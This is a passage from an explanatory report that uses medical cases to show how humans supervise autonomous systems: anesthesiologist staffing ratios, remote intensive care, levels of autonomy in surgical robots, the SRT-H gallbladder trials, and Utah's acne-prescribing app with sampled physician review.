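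According to a later review by Dexter, Epstein and Titler (2024), *Larger anesthesia practitioner per operating room ratios are needed*, 24 rooms need at least 14 anesthesiologists, or fewer than two rooms each, if they are to attend every critical event on over 90% of days. They also found that emergencies take much less staff time than examining patients before surgery, covering breaks and running the schedule. They conclude that AI and monitors designed to make operations safer have little or no potential to raise productivity. Similarly, in the robot laboratories, a better policy did not reduce the time people spent resetting the scene.

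### Do patients do worse when the doctor covers more rooms?

The largest study of outcomes is *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), by Burns and colleagues. It used records of major inpatient operations, excluding heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals from 2010 to 2017. From the times anesthesiologists signed in and out of each case, the researchers calculated how many operations, on average, the patient's anesthesiologist was covering. They then matched patients with similar health, operations and hospitals, leaving 578,815 for analysis. They counted deaths within 30 days together with six kinds of major complication, including heart problems, bleeding and infections.

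| Operations the anesthesiologist covered | Patients | Deaths or major complications, adjusted for risk | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | Baseline |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01–1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09–1.21) |

A further 48,555 patients had an anesthesiologist who covered only their operation. The first and last rows differ by 0.69 percentage points, or one additional patient harmed in every 145. If the ratio caused that difference, we can estimate how much more anesthesiologist time it would take to avoid it. If an operation takes three hours, a doctor covering an average of 3.5 rooms gives each operation 0.86 hours of working time, and one covering 1.5 rooms gives it two hours. Over 145 operations, the lower ratio takes about 166 more hours, roughly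 a month of one anesthesiologist's work for each death or major complication avoided.

But the study cannot establish that the ratio caused the extra complications, because matching removes only the differences that hospitals record. If a hidden factor doubled the risk of complications, and 40% of the busiest doctors' patients had it compared with 22% of the patients in the first row, it would explain the whole difference between the first and last rows. The study could also understate any effect of the ratio if hospitals give their sickest patients to doctors with fewer rooms. Sign-in times don't show which room the doctor was in when a problem began, and a doctor's absence would more obviously delay the treatment of low blood pressure than cause an infection. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s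 workload* that others need to replicate the result.

*Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, a review of observational studies, found a 44% higher risk of death or complications when one anesthesia clinician handed a patient over to another during surgery, though results varied widely between studies. In a randomized trial published in 2022 by Melanie Meersch and colleagues in Germany, 30% of patients in the handover group died, returned to the hospital or had serious complications, compared with 33% of those without a handover. The higher risk in the observational studies may therefore come largely from the kinds of operations that need a handover, such as long ones. There does not seem to be a comparable randomized trial of staffing ratios, so observational evidence on them calls for similar caution.

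Even so, the study by Burns and colleagues is better evidence than any robot company has published for its own ratio. The study was possible because hospitals record who was responsible for each patient at each minute and what happened afterward. It needed hundreds of thousands of patients to detect a difference of less than one percentage point. A company with 50 robots could not detect an effect that small in a reasonable time, so it would not notice if its operators were slightly overloaded.

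### Remote intensive care

In remote intensive care, doctors and nurses at a control center follow vital signs, test results and video from several hospitals, and call the bedside staff when something looks wrong. A center may have one doctor for more than 100 beds and one nurse for 30 to 40. As in anesthesia, other staff are already with the patient, so the remote team provides a second layer of oversight.

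Studies of remote intensive care have had mixed results. In 2009, Eric Thomas and colleagues compared six intensive care units before and after a remote team began watching them. Hospital deaths fell from 12.0% to 9.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for how ill the patients were. In 2011, Craig Lilly and colleagues reported a clear improvement in seven units, where deaths fell from 13.6% to 11.8%, and by more after adjustment. In 2024, Adriano Pereira and colleagues published a randomized trial, run in 30 Brazilian units, of having a remote specialist join daily rounds by video. It did not shorten intensive care stays or reduce deaths.

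The remote teams had different amounts of authority, which may explain part of the disagreement. For about two-thirds of patients in the 2009 study, doctors let the remote team intervene only in life-threatening emergencies. The remote team in Lilly's study could do more, and it also checked whether bedside staff were following recommended practices, such as preventing blood clots. But the hospital reorganized its care at the same time, so the remote monitoring may not have caused the improvement. The Brazilian trial tested daily advice rather than continuous monitoring. A robot company that adds a remote expert should decide in advance what that person may order the on-site staff to do.

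Alarms limit how many beds a remote team can follow. In 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in the intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital. At that rate, 100 beds would produce one alarm every 4.6 seconds. Most of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false, for much the same reason that most of a robot fleet's alarms are false when failures are rare. A remote center therefore needs software that combines several measurements and picks out the patients who are getting worse, rather than repeating every bedside alarm. Bedside staff still have to deal with the other alarms.

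### One surgeon, one robot

Most surgical robots have no autonomy to supervise. With the da Vinci, the most common system, one surgeon teleoperates one robot from a console, controlling every movement of the instruments, while an assistant and nurses work beside the patient. The robot steadies the surgeon's movements but does not work alone, so it does not free the surgeon for other work.

Researchers describe more independent robots with levels of autonomy. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied one such scale to the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* defines its five levels as follows:

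| Level | The robot | The surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out specific subtasks | Supervises them |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Performs entire tasks | Oversees them and can intervene |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs complete procedures | Rarely intervenes |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates alone | Has no part in the operation |

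The same review puts 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots at level 1 and 6% at level 3. These figures depend on the scale used. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* uses a scale that starts at level 0 and places most commercial systems at that level. *Surgery 4.0* assigns level 4 to laser eye surgery and to robots that mill bone for an implant, although a clinician supervises both.

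Those level 4 machines follow a program that the surgeon has approved. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in position before the laser starts cutting. Before a robot mills bone, the surgeon checks the plan and aligns it with the patient's anatomy. Like a delivery drone, the machine follows a path set in advance. A gallbladder is harder to plan for because it is soft, moves when the robot pulls on it, and differs from patient to patient, so researchers are trying learned policies.

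### SRT-H: eight gallbladders without a takeover

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a learned policy on pig gallbladders at Johns Hopkins University. The robot had to clip and cut the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies blood, a task of 17 steps. It did not perform the rest of the gallbladder removal.

The system has two learned parts. Every three seconds, a planner uses the five latest camera images to choose the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also detects mistakes by the robot and outputs corrections such as "move the right arm to the right." A second model turns the chosen instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. *ImitateCholec*, which describes the training data, reports more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders. According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), the demonstrators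 sometimes deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example by missing a grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

The policy completed all 17 steps on all eight new gallbladders without a human taking over. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one case the clip applier was about to close around both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* adds that the planner chose the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction evidently did not prevent the policy from finishing, since the planner could try again three seconds later.

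The robot still had to pause while someone loaded new clips or exchanged the clip applier for the cutter, a job a nurse would normally do. In a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer.

Eight successes in eight attempts are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. Small error rates add up over a long procedure. If each of 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed in 84% of operations. For the sequence to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.94% of the time. Human surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly three gallbladder removals per thousand. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's rate was no higher, researchers would need about 1,000 operations without an injury.

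*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) later tested a learned policy on four live rabbits, whose organs bleed and move with breathing, unlike an organ on a table. The robot used an instrument that cuts and seals tissue with electric current. The policy removed the appendix in three rabbits and was in control for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a surgeon's handover left one arm in an awkward position. As with a factory arm, the fastest protection did not depend on anyone watching. Separate software that enforces joint limits stopped the robot before the policy could act.

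### What the supervising surgeon would do

Axel Krieger, who helped lead the SRT-H work, told Science Friday that the surgeon would become the supervisor and could always stop the robot and finish the operation by hand. That would change the surgeon's job but not reduce the number of surgeons needed. The supervisor would have to watch closely, because a clip can close on the wrong tube within a second or two of the first visible sign of a mistake. The supervisor would also see about six mistakes per operation that the robot would correct itself, and would have to judge each time whether to wait. A surgeon who mostly watches would lose practice, as airline pilots do, but would still have to take over the most difficult cases.

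Some senior surgeons already move between two operating rooms, performing the critical parts of each operation while junior surgeons do the rest. Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit (2022), in *Double trouble with double-booking*, report that Massachusetts General Hospital paid more than $33 million in settlements over this practice, without admitting liability. One surgeon could supervise two robots in a similar way, with the software pausing before each critical step until the surgeon arrived. But a robot that has to wait for help cannot stop unexpected bleeding as a junior surgeon can, so each room would still need someone able to operate.

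### Utah's acne prescriptions: checking less over time

Doctors can reduce supervision more easily when the software makes a decision that they can review and change. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. The app examines photographs of the patient's face and a medical questionnaire. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) lists eight creams and gels it may prescribe. The app is not allowed to treat severe acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the reasons for excluding a patient.

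| Patients | What a physician checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, after the app has issued it |
| All later patients | A sample |

Accounts of the last stage differ. HealthDay reports that at least 10% of prescriptions are reviewed once a month, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* and Becker's Hospital Review describe a weekly sample. The company must also tell the state how often the physicians agree with the app, and report harmful reactions within 24 hours. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients have weekly follow-ups, and those who do not improve see a clinician.

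In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the physician learns just as much about the app's error rate but can only correct a mistake after the patient has the prescription. If the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate is probably below 3%, and if they find none among 500, it is probably below 0.6%. Both figures assume the physicians recognize every error, which is less likely if they see the app's answer before forming their own opinion.

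A random sample gives up some of this information in return for much less work:

probability of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of prescriptions checked)

Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checks 100 of them.

| Error rate | Errors per month | Errors nobody checks | Probability of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 99% |
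| 1% | 10 | 9 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.9 | 10% |

Sampling can therefore detect a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. It can also reveal a change in the error rate. If the normal rate is 1% and the company investigates when a month's sample contains four or more errors, it has a 74% chance of noticing in the first month that an update has raised the rate to 5%. By the end of that month, however, patients would have received about 50 wrong prescriptions. While the rate stayed at 1%, the company would investigate unnecessarily in about one month in 54.

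That delay is tolerable for acne creams because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using the cream. The physician can also repeat the decision from the same photographs and answers. The Utah Medical Licensing Board was more worried about an earlier pilot that renewed existing prescriptions for many kinds of drugs, and the state removed two drugs from that program's list.

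A surgeon who reviewed recordings of every tenth robot operation could also estimate how often the robot misplaces a clip, but could not undo a cut bile duct. Much of a warehouse arm's work is more like the prescriptions, because mistakes can be corrected afterward. An inspector can open every tenth box before it leaves the building and replace a wrong bottle, and if one arm's boxes contain many errors, the warehouse can hold back the rest. Inspecting boxes would not help a worker whose hand the arm had crushed.

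A person can review some irreversible movements before they happen. A surgical robot could stop before each cut, show the surgeon the planned cut, and wait for approval. If the patient is stable enough to wait, the surgeon would have time to look properly. Utah's later stages would not suit such a robot, because if the surgeon reviewed only every tenth cut, the other nine would be made without a check beforehand.
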